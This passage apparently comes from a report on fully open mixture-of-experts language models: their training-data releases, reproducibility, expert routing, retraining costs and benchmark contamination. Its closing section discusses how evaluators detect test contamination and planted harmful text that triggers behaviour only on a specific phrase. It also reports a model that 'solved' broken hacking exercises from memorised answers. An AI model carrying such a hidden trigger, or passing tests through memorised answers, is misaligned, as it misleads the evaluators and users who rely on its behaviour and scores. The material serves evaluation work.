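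Marco-MoE (2026) is a multilingual model upcycled from a dense model. Liu and colleagues count it as fully open, but as with LLaMA-MoE, this is accurate only if the dense model's pretraining text is also public.

AMD trained Instella-MoE from scratch, so it has no hidden earlier corpus. For pretraining, Liu and colleagues list eight public datasets:

- web pages: Nemotron-CC-v2
- mathematics: Nemotron-CC-Math-v1, MegaMath and FineMath
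- code: RefineCode and Nemotron-Pretraining-Code-v1
- question-and-answer text: Nemotron-Pretraining-SFT-v1
- everything else: 13 parts of TxT360, including court opinions, patents, European Parliament proceedings and old books.

The technical report gives no shares for these eight datasets but includes much more detail about the later, smaller training stages. For example, after pretraining, AMD trained three copies of the model on slightly different mixtures of about 100 billion tokens each and averaged their parameters. Liu and colleagues state how many tokens each copy received from each source that varied between the mixtures. The averaged model scored 80.9 on AMD's tests, compared with 79.7 for the best single copy.

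An outsider can therefore collect Instella-MoE's pretraining text but would have to find the proportions in the released training settings or guess them. AMD also released fewer checkpoints than Ai2 had, with one from the end of each of six major stages and none from partway through the 7.1-trillion-token pretraining run. Instella-MoE is a better model than OLMoE, but OLMoE is still more useful for studying how a model changes during pretraining.

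### How much of its data Nvidia released

Four of Instella-MoE's eight pretraining datasets come from Nvidia, which collects and publishes them while building its own Nemotron models. In December 2025, Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Nano, the smallest of three planned MoE models. It expected the other two, Super and Ultra, to have about 100 billion and 500 billion parameters. The figures here apply only to Nano, because a developer can change its training data between model sizes.

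Nvidia's technical report, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), states that the company is providing "most of the data" used in training, but gives no percentage and doesn't list what Nvidia withheld. Readers can still check part of the claim. Nvidia trained Nano on 25 trillion tokens, including more than 3 trillion unique tokens that it had not used for the previous generation. It uploaded most of this new text in four datasets. One holds 2.5 trillion tokens of web text, and another holds 428 billion tokens of web pages about code. A third holds about 270 billion tokens of specialised synthetic text, judging by how much of it a later project used. These three total 3.2 trillion tokens, and the fourth adds code from GitHub, so nearly all the new text seems to be public. Much of the older text is also public, since AMD could train on it.

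The training mixture had 15 categories, and at least three have no obvious match among the four new datasets. These three are academic text, text in 19 languages other than English, and "Crawl++", which combines OpenWebText with data from BigScience and Reddit. Parts of these are available elsewhere, but an outsider would have to work out which versions Nvidia used.

Two other details make an exact copy difficult. After training began, Nvidia noticed that its quality filter had given high scores to some pages it had machine-translated into English that were uninformative, such as advertisements. It filtered the translated text again before publishing it and removed about 10.6% of the tokens. The public version is slightly better for training a new model, but it lacks some text that Nano was trained on. Nvidia also describes its GitHub collection as "code references", which suggests users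 have to fetch the original files themselves. Any file since deleted would be missing.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* gives the share of each category in both phases of pretraining, but not the number of passes through each dataset. A third party could use the published material to assemble a similar mixture, but not an identical one.

Nvidia's release is most valuable for its synthetic text, which outsiders can't recreate from the web. Nvidia used Qwen3, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to reword good but not outstanding web pages from 110 Common Crawl snapshots, which produced 2.1 trillion tokens. It uploaded most of its synthetic text, unlike Tencent, which had kept Hunyuan-Large's private.

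Anyone can search these reworded pages, but Qwen3 wrote them, and Alibaba has not disclosed the text it trained Qwen3 on. A model trained on open data can therefore pick up facts or habits from an undisclosed corpus. For example, Nvidia found that some of the models that generated its synthetic fine-tuning answers had occasionally promoted nationalistic narratives, so it searched for phrases such as "our party" and deleted the answers that contained them. People who build on the published text can search for other such patterns only if they know what to look for.

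### Soofi S, built mostly on Nvidia's data

A German consortium used Nvidia's datasets to train Soofi S, an MoE model from July 2026 that copies Nemotron 3 Nano's architecture exactly. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes training the model from scratch on 26.7 trillion tokens with a larger share of German.

Droste and colleagues report each dataset's size, number of passes and share of training. They also list datasets they considered but left out. By their figures, Nvidia's public collections supplied about 19 of the 23 trillion tokens available for the first phase, or 82%. The rest came mainly from other open projects.

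Soofi S has the same architecture as Nano and was trained on much of the same text. It averaged 77.3 on the team's English tests, against 76.7 for Nano, and scored 85.3 in German, against 80.7. So Nvidia released enough for others to reach similar scores on these tests, though they could not rebuild its exact corpus.

Droste and colleagues estimate that outsiders can obtain about 99% of the training mixture for Soofi S. The exception is Genios, an archive of 193 million articles from 916 German newspapers and trade publications, which supplied 1.3% of the data in the first training phase. The consortium bought a licence to train on the articles but not to republish them.

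The token counts for the first two phases come from the datasets' own descriptions and were made with different tokenizers, so the shares are approximate. Some of the German text came from a pre-release version of a web corpus, and the final version may differ.

Soon after the release, people outside the project found a serious mistake in the published data. The team had added reworded questions from the training sets of 25 standard benchmarks, but one of these, the science test GPQA, has no training set. Its test questions are stored online under the default label "train", and the team's software selected them by that label. As a result, Soofi S was trained on reworded versions of questions that the team later used to grade it.

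The error was very hard to notice during training. The practice questions made up only about 0.05% of the second phase, and the model's score on the hardest part of GPQA rose gradually over that phase from 32.3 to 43.4, in line with its progress on other tests. Droste and colleagues confirmed the mistake, found three more benchmarks with the same problem, and withdrew the GPQA results. They also published a corrected dataset, though anyone who wants to repeat the original training run would need the faulty version.

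Outsiders caught this error because they could read the text. They could not have found the same mistake in data that a developer had only described as "question-and-answer text."

### Larger models and the code to train them

Two non-profit groups are working towards much larger fully open MoE models. One is Marin, an Open Athena project that publishes its plans and results during training. In October 2026 it released Snowball, a 67-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens. Feuer (2026) writes in *Post-Training in the Open* that everything needed to reproduce the model is on GitHub and the chat service Discord. Even if so, a reader has to piece the record together from discussion threads, which is harder than using a corpus with one download page.

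Snowball also shows why open developers are moving to MoE designs. Its pretrained version beat Marin's earlier dense 32-billion-parameter model on the tests Marin had used when launching that model, with a tenth of the training computation.

Marin began training a far larger model in August 2026, with 535 billion total and 23 billion active parameters. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a plan for about three months of pretraining on 18 trillion tokens. The group documented the data and architecture publicly from the start and published a prediction of the model's final error. The result of an earlier 129-billion-parameter run had come within 1% of the prediction. Publishing such predictions makes it harder for a developer to claim that it planned an unexpected result.

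On 1 October 2026, Ai2 released Olmo-core 3, training code whose redesigned MoE system is meant to work for models with around a trillion parameters. Wiggers (2026), in *Introducing Olmo-core 3*, calls it one of the core systems behind the next generation of Ai2's Olmo models.

The announced 2.7-fold speedup is relative to Ai2's own previous code, as AI Founders' *Ai2's "Trillion-Parameter" MoE Stack Never Trained a Trillion-Parameter Model* (2026) points out, so it doesn't show how the new code compares with other developers' code. Ai2 also ran the new code with a 1.2-trillion-parameter model, but only to measure speed, and the routers in that run chose experts at random instead of learning. Random choices spread the tokens fairly evenly, while a router in training can overload some experts and slow the others down, so a real training run might be slower.

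Training code is still worth having at this scale, because most developers of large MoE models don't release theirs. Olmo-core 3 has an Apache licence and does not depend on Megatron, Nvidia's widely used training software. But Ai2 announced no new MoE language model between August and November 2026. Its Olmicro language models, released on 30 November, have at most 2.7 billion parameters.

If Ai2 releases a large MoE model as fully as its dense ones, other groups that can afford the computation will be able to retrain it. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google engineers have already retrained the dense Olmo 3 7B on Google's own chips.

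### The performance gap in 2026

Developers of fully open models ran all the 2026 comparisons below, and each included its own model. The table adds Nvidia's comparison from 2025.

| Who ran the tests | Model with open data | Open-weight MoE model | Result for the open-data model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2025 | Nemotron 3 Nano | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Ahead on 14 of 18 tests |
| AMD, 2026 | Instella-MoE: 76.7 | Moonlight: 76.2 | 0.5 points ahead |
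| Soofi team, 2026, in English | Soofi S: 77.3 | Qwen3.5 35B-A3B: 81.3 | 4.0 points behind |
| Soofi team, 2026, in German | Soofi S: 85.3 | Qwen3.5 35B-A3B: 87.6 | 2.3 points behind |
| Marin team, 2026 | Snowball | The best of similar size | 9 to 15 months behind |

The comparison of Soofi S with Qwen3.5 is the most informative because both models are recent and use about 3 billion active parameters, and the Soofi team tested them with the same questions and settings. The team also reported a result unfavourable to its own model. The gap varied a lot by subject. Qwen3.5 led by 9 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and by 20 points on competition mathematics in German, but Soofi S led by 7 points on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs.

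Some of that lead in programming may be misleading. On LBPP, a programming test designed to limit contamination, Soofi S scored 31.0 and Qwen3.5 32.4. Soofi S's training also included questions resembling those in several benchmarks. Alibaba may have trained Qwen3.5 in the same way, but outsiders can't check.

AMD's result makes open-data models look stronger mainly because of the models it chose for comparison. The only other open-weight MoE models it tested were Moonlight, from 2025, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, from 2024. AMD left out Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, although it tested two smaller dense Qwen3.5 models. The larger of these, with 4 billion parameters, had a higher overall average than Instella-MoE, at 79.5. Instella-MoE's half-point lead over Moonlight also depends on two programming tests. On the other 11 tests, Moonlight averages 81.2 and Instella-MoE 79.9.

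Instella-MoE did better after fine-tuning. Its final version averaged 73.2, compared with 69.7 for the same small Qwen3.5 model and 70.5 for a small Gemma 4 model. Moonlight scored only 41.0, but it was not built to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers, which helps on several of the tests.

Marin measures the gap as a length of time. Feuer puts Snowball at about the level of gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025, almost 15 months earlier. That interval fits the upper end of the range he gives.

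Scores from different evaluations can't be combined. Nvidia reported 65.1 for Nano on MMLU-Pro, but the Soofi team measured 51.6 for the same model with a different setup. Even within one project, a small setting can affect scores more than any difference between models. Soofi S scored 9.8 on a set of 500 mathematics problems when the team's software at first cut off long answers, and 79.4 when the team let it finish them.

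In 2026, MoE models with open data probably trail the best open-weight ones by a few points in English at about 3 billion active parameters. These tests don't measure the gap for much larger models, but it is probably wider there because no model with open data in these comparisons is close in size to DeepSeek-V4 or Kimi K3.

### What a full release costs and who pays

Most of the money goes on training, which costs the same whether or not the developer publishes the data. Training Soofi S took about 253,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia's B200 chips. At an assumed price of $4 an hour, that is roughly $1 million, excluding salaries, failed experiments and data preparation. Releasing the data adds much less. OLMoE's corpus is 17.4 terabytes of text, and storing one copy would cost around $350 a month at a typical cloud price of about two cents per gigabyte. Downloads and staff time for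 documentation cost more than storage, but still little compared with training.

A larger, indirect drawback of publishing everything is that a developer has to do without text that it may use but not share. The Soofi consortium chose to include German newspapers, and so gave up a complete release. This creates an awkward incentive, because a developer that pays publishers for their text is less able to release its corpus than one that collects similar text from the web and takes the legal risk.

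Publishing data also exposes mistakes. The Soofi team had to withdraw results, recalculate its averages for every model and issue a corrected dataset. Readers learn less about a developer's errors when nobody can inspect its data, so a company trying to win customers might prefer to keep its corpus private. But the corrections make Soofi's remaining results more believable.

The organisations that release their training data don't depend mainly on selling access to a model. Ai2 and Open Athena are non-profits, and Ai2 says it is "not here to make profits" but to spread the benefits of AI. The German economy ministry paid for Soofi S as part of an effort to reduce dependence on foreign technology. AMD and Nvidia sell chips, and a good open model gives other groups a reason to buy more of them.

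Nvidia supplied most of the text for Soofi S and half the pretraining datasets for Instella-MoE. The Nvidia datasets already online will remain useful for years but will slowly go out of date. If Nvidia stopped publishing new ones, smaller groups would have to filter Common Crawl and generate trillions of synthetic tokens themselves, and few have the computing power to do that.

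## What cannot be reproduced without the training data

In 2023, two groups trained copies of Meta's LLaMA 1 on a corpus rebuilt from Meta's description of the original training data. The copies did nearly as well as the original, so a good description can be enough to make a similar model. But from the description alone, nobody outside Meta could tell which of the remaining differences came from the training text. This problem is harder for researchers who study MoE models, because the training text also affects how the router assigns tokens to experts.

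### Two copies of LLaMA

Meta named LLaMA 1's seven data sources and described each in about a paragraph. The *RedPajama* project tried to recreate the dataset from those descriptions and listed the points on which it had to guess.

| Source | What Meta's description left open | What the project did |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Which five snapshots | Took one from each year from 2019 to 2023 |
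| Common Crawl | How the quality classifier worked | Trained a simple one on 300,000 pages that Wikipedia cites |
| Common Crawl | The cut-off for a good page | Chose the value that left about as much text as Meta had |
| GitHub | The rules for removing poor files | Wrote its own, based on line length, file type and similar features |
| Wikipedia | The exact copy | Took the newest, from March 2023 |
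| Books | How to remove near-duplicates | Chose a standard method |

Meta's snapshots came from 2017 to 2020, so at least three of the project's five must be different. The rebuilt corpus, at 1.2 trillion tokens, had the same kinds of text as Meta's in roughly the same amounts, but many of its documents were different.

The project used the corpus to train RedPajama-INCITE, a 7-billion-parameter model, on Summit, a US government supercomputer. Summit's GPUs (graphics processors, the chips that do most AI training) were too old for the number format developers normally use, so the team had to use a less suitable one and adjust the parameters in smaller steps. OpenLM Research's *OpenLLaMA* describes another 7-billion-parameter copy of LLaMA, which two Berkeley researchers trained on the same corpus with Google's chips and the original model's published settings.

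Both groups scored four tests in the same way. LLaMA appears twice below because the two groups got slightly different scores for it.

| Test | LLaMA (RedPajama's tests) | RedPajama-INCITE | LLaMA (OpenLM's tests) | OpenLLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (likeliest ending) | 76.2 | 70.4 | 73 | 72 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 70.4 | 64.2 | 68 | 67 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 78.1 | 77.4 | 78 | 77 |
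| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 41.5 | 39.3 | 41 | 38 |
| **Average** | **66.5** | **62.8** | **65.0** | **63.5** |

RedPajama-INCITE is almost 4 points behind LLaMA, and OpenLLaMA is 1.5 points behind. Both were trained on the same corpus, so much of RedPajama-INCITE's larger gap probably has another cause, most likely Summit's number format and the smaller steps. The RedPajama team suspected both the hardware and missing details in Meta's description, but could not separate their effects with a single run.

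The remaining 1.5 points are just as hard to explain. OpenLM Research writes that the dataset is the only difference between its setup and Meta's, but it also trained its own tokenizer. Chance could also account for some of the gap, because Meta might have got a slightly different score if it had trained LLaMA again.

Both groups also published averages that make their copies look better than they are. OpenLM Research reports an average of 55 for its model and 53 for LLaMA, but without two of the 21 scores, both average about 54. The RedPajama team reports an average of 68.8 on eight tests for both RedPajama-INCITE and LLaMA. Its table gives LLaMA 53% on ARC-Easy, an easier set of science questions, where OpenLM Research measured 68%. The lower figure matches a different way of scoring the test, so the table probably contains the wrong number. On HELM, a broader collection of tests, LLaMA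 leads RedPajama-INCITE by 4.1 points.

The description of LLaMA's training data was good enough to produce a model of about the same ability. But nobody can tell from either copy whether LLaMA was trained on a particular web page.

### Changing only the data

The LLaMA copies differ from the original in several ways at once. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports 416 experiments that changed only the training text, keeping the architecture, training settings and number of tokens fixed for each model size. Most of the text came from a 240-trillion-token pool of web pages, and the best resulting dataset became the main source for OLMoE's corpus.

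The main filtering tool was a small classifier that scores pages by how much they resemble a set of good examples. Changing only the details of this filter raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the MMLU exam questions from 35% to 44%. In a separate comparison, two models of that size were each trained on 280 billion tokens from differently filtered web collections, and they scored 37.3% and 50.8% on MMLU.

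Even the method of converting web pages to plain text affected model performance. A 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 20.7 when trained on the text that Common Crawl supplies, and more than 24 when trained on text from either of two other extraction programs. The score combines 22 tests, on a scale where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect.

Li and colleagues also tested how useful it is to know a data mixture. They took LLaMA 1's published shares, 67% web pages and 33% Wikipedia, books, code and other sources, and tried them with different web text. Adding the non-web sources raised the score by 2.2 points when the web pages came from C4, but lowered it by 1.2 points when the pages had gone through the new filter. The same shares can therefore help or hurt, depending on filtering that the shares don't describe. This seriously limits the usefulness of data that a developer has only described,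 such as the mixtures for GPT-3 and GLaM.

All these models were dense. Muennighoff and colleagues made a similar comparison for MoE models, training on OLMoE's corpus and on an older Ai2 corpus with the same settings. OLMoE's corpus gave clearly better results on all three tests they plotted, especially MMLU. They point out that Li's team had chosen its filters partly by their effect on MMLU, so the MMLU gain may overstate the general improvement.

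### How the text shapes routing

The training text determines the parameter values in both dense and MoE models, and in an MoE model it also determines which parameters each token uses.

Xue and colleagues found that OpenMoE's router assigns tokens to experts mostly without regard to context. It sends the word ending "ed" to the same few experts, whatever word or sentence it appears in. It also groups similar tokens, so one expert handles "have", "has" and "had", while another handles "can", "will" and "would".

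These assignments barely changed between checkpoints, even after the team cut the share of code and switched to a different training task. The researchers suggest that the pattern reinforces itself because, once an expert has learned to handle a token, sending it to another expert gives a worse prediction, and training pushes the router back to its earlier choice.

Muennighoff and colleagues measured the same effect in OLMoE. For each token, they calculated the share of a checkpoint's eight chosen experts that the finished model also chose. Random choices would overlap by 12.5% on average. The overlap was as high as 60% in some layers after 1% of pretraining, or about 20 billion tokens, and about 80% after 40% of pretraining. The first layer settled much more slowly than the others.

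If routing forms this early, the text used first in training could affect it more than the same text used later. No one can prove this from the checkpoints alone. A researcher would need the corpus to test it, for example by training two small models on the same text in different orders and comparing their routers.

OpenMoE also shows how a router can fail on unfamiliar text. Each expert can process only a limited number of tokens, so the model drops some, and these tend to come late in a text. On text like its pretraining corpus, the model dropped few tokens even beyond position 1,500. On instructions and multilingual text, it dropped a large share of the late tokens. Xue and colleagues think this explains why the chat version's second replies are weak. Fine-tuning on conversations hardly helped, which fits their finding that routing settles early in training.

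The researchers then looked for the same behaviour in two models whose training data is not public. DeepSeekMoE's routing also follows token identity, but Mixtral's does not. They suspect that Mistral AI built Mixtral from its dense Mistral 7B, in which case the experts would have started out nearly identical. Neither model normally drops tokens, but both dropped tokens late in the sequence when the researchers limited how many each expert could process.

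Neither developer had released intermediate checkpoints, so outside researchers could not test whether routing had settled early in either model. They can study a router's behavior from the final weights, but they need earlier checkpoints to find out when it learned that behavior.

### The dispute over shared experts

Shared experts process every token. They are meant to learn what all tokens need, such as basic grammar, so that the other experts don't each have to. DeepSeekMoE has two shared experts in each MoE layer, while OLMoE has none. Each team based its choice on its own experiments.

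Dai and colleagues trained small models with 2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of DeepSeek's private text. In the first design, the router picked two of 16 experts for each token. They then changed one expert to a shared expert, which processes every token, and the router picked one of the other 15. The new version did better on most tests.

Switching off the shared expert in a finished model and running one more routed expert instead raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 1.808 to 2.414. This large increase is weaker evidence for shared experts than it looks, because a model trained with one will depend on it. A model trained without one might have learned to predict text equally well.

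Muennighoff and colleagues compared two models with the same total and active parameters. One picks four of 32 experts, and the other picks three of 31 and adds a shared expert. The model with the shared expert performed slightly worse. They suggest that sharing makes the model less flexible because it cuts the number of possible expert combinations per layer from 35,960 to 4,495.

The reduction in possible expert combinations can't fully explain why the OLMoE and DeepSeek results disagree. In DeepSeek's experiment, sharing one expert also cut the combinations by 87.5%, from 120 to 15, but the results improved. The proportion of active experts that are shared doesn't explain the disagreement either, since it was a quarter in both the OLMoE test and DeepSeek's 16-billion-parameter model.

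Later research mostly supports DeepSeek's position. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) varied the proportion of shared experts from zero to 83% and found that a low but nonzero proportion usually gave the lowest loss. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), which fitted its formulas to 446 training runs, also found a clear benefit from shared experts.

*Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that shared experts dominate a layer's output in small models. The output therefore changes less when the router picks different experts, and the router explores fewer alternatives during training.

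The training text might explain part of the disagreement. DeepSeek used mainly English and Chinese text, while OLMoE's corpus is mostly filtered English web pages. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to suspect this. In its simplified setting, a shared expert helps when it can learn the common part of the problem better than the routed experts can. That common part could well differ between two corpora, both in size and in how easy it is to learn.

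To test this, a researcher would train both designs on both corpora with at least three random seeds each, keeping everything else the same, for a total of at least 12 runs. If the benefit of sharing differed between the corpora by more than it varied between seeds, the text would be at least part of the explanation. If sharing helped equally on both, the cause would have to be something else, such as the number of experts or the training settings.

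Only DeepSeek can run this experiment exactly, because only it has the first corpus. Outsiders could substitute public English and Chinese text. A clear difference would support the data explanation, but finding none would not rule it out, because DeepSeek's text might have had some property that the substitute lacked.

### Whether experts specialise by subject

The results for OpenMoE and OLMoE also differ on whether experts specialise by subject. Xue and colleagues ran text from the different parts of RedPajama through OpenMoE and found that most experts did not. One received slightly more code and another slightly more text from books. Experts specialised more by natural language, and Japanese and Korean text, for example, tended to go to the same expert.

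Muennighoff and colleagues found that OLMoE's experts specialize by subject much more than Mixtral's. One expert in OLMoE's first layer processed nearly all the tokens from scientific papers, whereas an even spread would give each expert 12.5%. General web text was spread much more evenly. In the same test, Mixtral's experts specialized little by subject, as Mistral AI's researchers had found earlier.

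Muennighoff and colleagues, like Xue's team, attribute the weak subject specialisation of Mixtral's experts to the model's probable origin in a dense model. That may be right, but Xue's team trained OpenMoE from scratch, and its experts don't specialise much by subject either. OLMoE differs from OpenMoE in other ways that could affect specialisation. It has more and smaller experts, and code made up only 2.5% of its training text, compared with about half of OpenMoE's early text.

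The two findings may also be more compatible than they seem. One OLMoE expert, active on both scientific papers and code, mostly handles units and measurements such as "GHz". One OpenMoE expert tends to receive equals signs and line breaks, so it is used heavily on mathematics and code. An expert that appears to specialize in a subject can therefore be specializing in the tokens common in it. But in OLMoE's later layers, the choice of expert depends more on the token the model is about to produce than on the one it has just read, so the identity of the input token isn't the whole explanation.

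Researchers can study how training text affects a model by training a small model with OLMoE's design on OpenMoE's data mixture, and another with OpenMoE's design on OLMoE's. Outsiders can do this because OLMoE's corpus is available and most of OpenMoE's can still be rebuilt. They can't do the same for Mixtral because its training data isn't public.

### The cost of training again

Missing training data matters little in practice if hardly anyone could afford to retrain a large model with it. The cost can be estimated for OLMoE because Ai2 published the figures. Training took 256 Nvidia H100 GPUs about 10 days, or roughly 61,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $184,000 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour.

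A standard estimate of the arithmetic is six operations per active parameter per token, about two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For OLMoE, this gives:

$$6 \times (1.3 \times 10^{9}) \times (5.133 \times 10^{12}) \approx 4.0 \times 10^{22}$$

The OLMoE paper gives 3 × 10²² because it rounds the model to one billion active parameters and the text to 5 trillion tokens. By the same formula, DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, needed about 80 times as much computation as OLMoE. A university group with a good grant could repeat OLMoE's training, but very few organisations could repeat DeepSeek-V3's, so the objection is right about fully retraining the largest models.

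Most questions about data can be answered without a full rerun, however. The smallest experiments in *DataComp-LM* use a 412-million-parameter model and 8.2 billion tokens, and take 26 H100-hours. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of preparing data at this size and at 7 billion parameters, and the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.84. Results from a 2.8-billion-parameter model, which takes 740 H100-hours, had a correlation of 0.98 with those at 7 billion. A group with a modest budget can therefore find out which of two corpora is probably better, if it has both.

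The 12 runs proposed for the shared-expert dispute would also need little compute. Training a model the size of DeepSeek's small ones, with 0.3 billion active parameters, on 100 billion tokens would take about 280 GPU-hours at OLMoE's efficiency. All 12 runs would take around 3,300 GPU-hours, or 5% of OLMoE's training time, though the total could be higher because small models often use the hardware less efficiently.

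In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) used small training runs to compare many MoE models with between 8 and 256 experts per layer. They trained every model on the same 125 billion tokens of web pages, mathematics, scientific text and code. Adding experts kept improving TriviaQA scores. On the mathematics test GSM8K, more experts raised scores only up to a point and then lowered them, even though the models were still getting better at predicting their training text.

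The trivia result supports Xue's explanation of OpenMoE's TriviaQA score, that a model with more total parameters can store more facts. Nakamura and colleagues trained every model on the same text, so differences in data can't account for their result. They also released their checkpoints, code and logs for others to check.

Having the same data also helped Muennighoff and colleagues test an earlier estimate about upcycling a dense model. Previous work had suggested that a model trained from scratch would need 120% of the dense model's original computation to catch up with the upcycled one. In their test, it caught up after about 500 billion tokens, 25% of the 2 trillion used to train the dense model. They note that the earlier work used a different type of model and router, so each figure could be right for its own setup.

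Intermediate checkpoints can save even more computation. The last 100 billion tokens of OLMoE's pretraining took about 2% of the run, or 1,200 GPU-hours. An outsider could start from a checkpoint saved just before that stage, rerun the stage without the mathematics pages, and see how the finished model changes. This requires the corpus as well as the checkpoint, and ideally the training program's saved internal state.

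Small experiments can also mislead. When the OLMoE team compared two ways of choosing a model's random starting values, the results were similar until about 450 billion tokens, when one run became unstable. A researcher who stopped at 100 billion tokens would have missed the difference.

### What the data does not settle

Someone with the complete corpus could still train a noticeably different model, for example by using the documents in a different order. To repeat OLMoE's training exactly, an outsider also needs Ai2's shuffling program and its random seed. Order may matter more than usual for an MoE model if its routing forms during the first few billion tokens of training.

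The starting values of the parameters are random too. To reproduce them, an outsider needs the seed and the rule for drawing the values, and Muennighoff and colleagues found that neither OpenMoE's paper nor JetMoE's states the rule. OpenMoE's data could be rebuilt when the model came out, but a reader could not have set up the same training run from the paper alone.

Hardware is harder to control. Different chips, or different numbers of the same chip, can add the same numbers in a different order, and the order can change the total because computers round the result of each addition. For example, a chip that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, so adding 0.4 twice still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. In an MoE model, these differences can also change which expert a token goes to.

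MoE models also have a source of variation that dense models lack, because tokens in the same batch can affect one another's routing. If an expert in a model like OpenMoE can process 100 tokens and 110 are routed to it, ten are dropped. With the same documents grouped into different batches, other tokens might have been dropped, or none, and the model would have learned something slightly different from the same text. OLMoE avoids this problem by never dropping tokens, but it calculates its penalty for uneven use of experts over a batch, so the grouping of documents still affects training.

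A developer can publish the seeds, document order and batch settings with almost no effort. Exact arithmetic on other hardware is much harder to guarantee, and few researchers need it. They more often need to know how much results vary by chance between runs, to judge whether a small gap, such as the one in OLMoE's shared-expert test, is larger than chance would explain. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they could not explore this variation sufficiently. With an open corpus, other groups can measure it by training the same small model several times.

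## What safety evaluators cannot check without the training data

Safety evaluators may want to know five things about a model's training text: whether it contained the test questions, whether it contained a particular document, whether the developer removed dangerous material, whether someone planted harmful text, and which text led to a given behaviour. With the training data, they can look for the answers directly. Without it, they have fairly good substitutes for checking whether test scores are reliable and whether the model lacks dangerous knowledge, but weak ones for the other three questions.

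| Question | With the corpus | Without it | How well the substitute works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were the tests in the training data? | Search for the questions | Write a new test of the same kind | It can reveal inflated scores, but not their cause |
| Was a given text used? | Search for the text | Membership inference | Close to guessing for a single document |
| Was dangerous knowledge removed? | Scan the text for it | Try to bring the knowledge back by fine-tuning | Fairly well, if the weights are available |
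| Was harmful text planted? | Search for a suspicious phrase | Test the model's behaviour | Badly, because the model may behave normally until it meets the phrase |
| Where did a behaviour come from? | Find related text, then retrain without it | Train other models on similar text | It shows what could cause the behaviour, not what did |

### Were the tests in the training data?

A model that has learned a test's answers in training looks more capable than it is, and on a test of honesty or refusals it could look safer. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman et al., 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. Anthropic had reported that its models had suddenly improved at solving hacking exercises. The research group Transluce then found that Claude 3.5 had memorised the answers to some exercises and "solved" them even though they were broken.

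Test questions reach the training text in several ways. Researchers publish tests online, where web crawlers collect them, and some tests reuse Wikipedia articles that are already in most corpora. A company can also store the questions that evaluators send to its model and train on them later.

With the corpus, an evaluator can measure the overlap by cutting each test question into short runs of words and looking for each run in the training text. Take the ten-word question "Maya picks 12 apples and gives 5 to her brother", cut into runs of seven words. A text of m words contains m − n + 1 runs of n words, so there are four runs here:

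$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{runs found in the corpus}}{m - n + 1} = \frac{3}{10 - 7 + 1} = 75\%$$

The overlap is 75% if the corpus contains a page with the same sentence but "friend" in place of "brother", because only the last of the four runs is missing. If the page instead has "then gives" in place of "and gives", the overlap is zero because all four runs include the changed word, even though the page would help a model with the question just as much.

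Overlap can also be high by coincidence. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri et al., 2024) compared the Pile's training text with documents EleutherAI had kept out of it. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word runs in held-out Wikipedia articles also appeared in the training text, as did 76.9% of the runs in held-out code. An evaluator therefore has to read the matches as well as count them. Reading the training data also helps an evaluator find reworded questions, like those in Soofi S's data, which a search for exact runs could easily miss.

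Without the corpus, an evaluator can write a new test that closely resembles the old one. If a model does much worse on the new test, its old score was probably inflated. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, the school mathematics test, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their employer, the data company Scale AI, paid people about $180,000 to write and check problems without help from language models. The resulting test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems similar to GSM8K's in number of steps and size of answer.

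The comparison works only if the two tests are equally hard. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models trained only on text from before GSM8K's publication also scored about the same on both tests, though neither could solve many problems.

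The results include several MoE models. The last column comes from a second prompt, whose worked examples did not come from GSM8K.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop in points | Drop with the second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 59.1 | 55.7 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, chat version | 66.0 | 63.0 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 76.7 | 74.8 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, chat version | 87.2 | 84.6 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
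| DBRX | 73.1 | 71.9 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| DBRX, chat version | 73.0 | 72.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

All four Mixtral models did worse on the new problems with both prompts, and Zhang, Da and colleagues list Mistral AI's models among the families systematically overfitted to GSM8K. But the drops are small. The worst model in the study, the dense Yi-6B-Chat, lost 8 points, while the best closed models lost almost nothing. The drop for Mixtral 8x7B could also be due to chance. The paper reports a p-value of 0.038 from a test it describes as two-sided, but 0.038 is the one-sided value. The two-sided value is about 0.077, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

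Even a clear drop in score from GSM8K to the new questions wouldn't show that Mistral AI had trained Mixtral on the test. It could have trained the model on similar problems, or chosen the version that scored best on GSM8K. The researchers looked for memorisation by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of the old questions. Of all the models they measured, the pretrained Mixtral 8x22B assigned the lowest probability and its chat version the highest, yet the two had similar drops. Outsiders can't search the training corpus for the questions because Mistral AI has not disclosed it.

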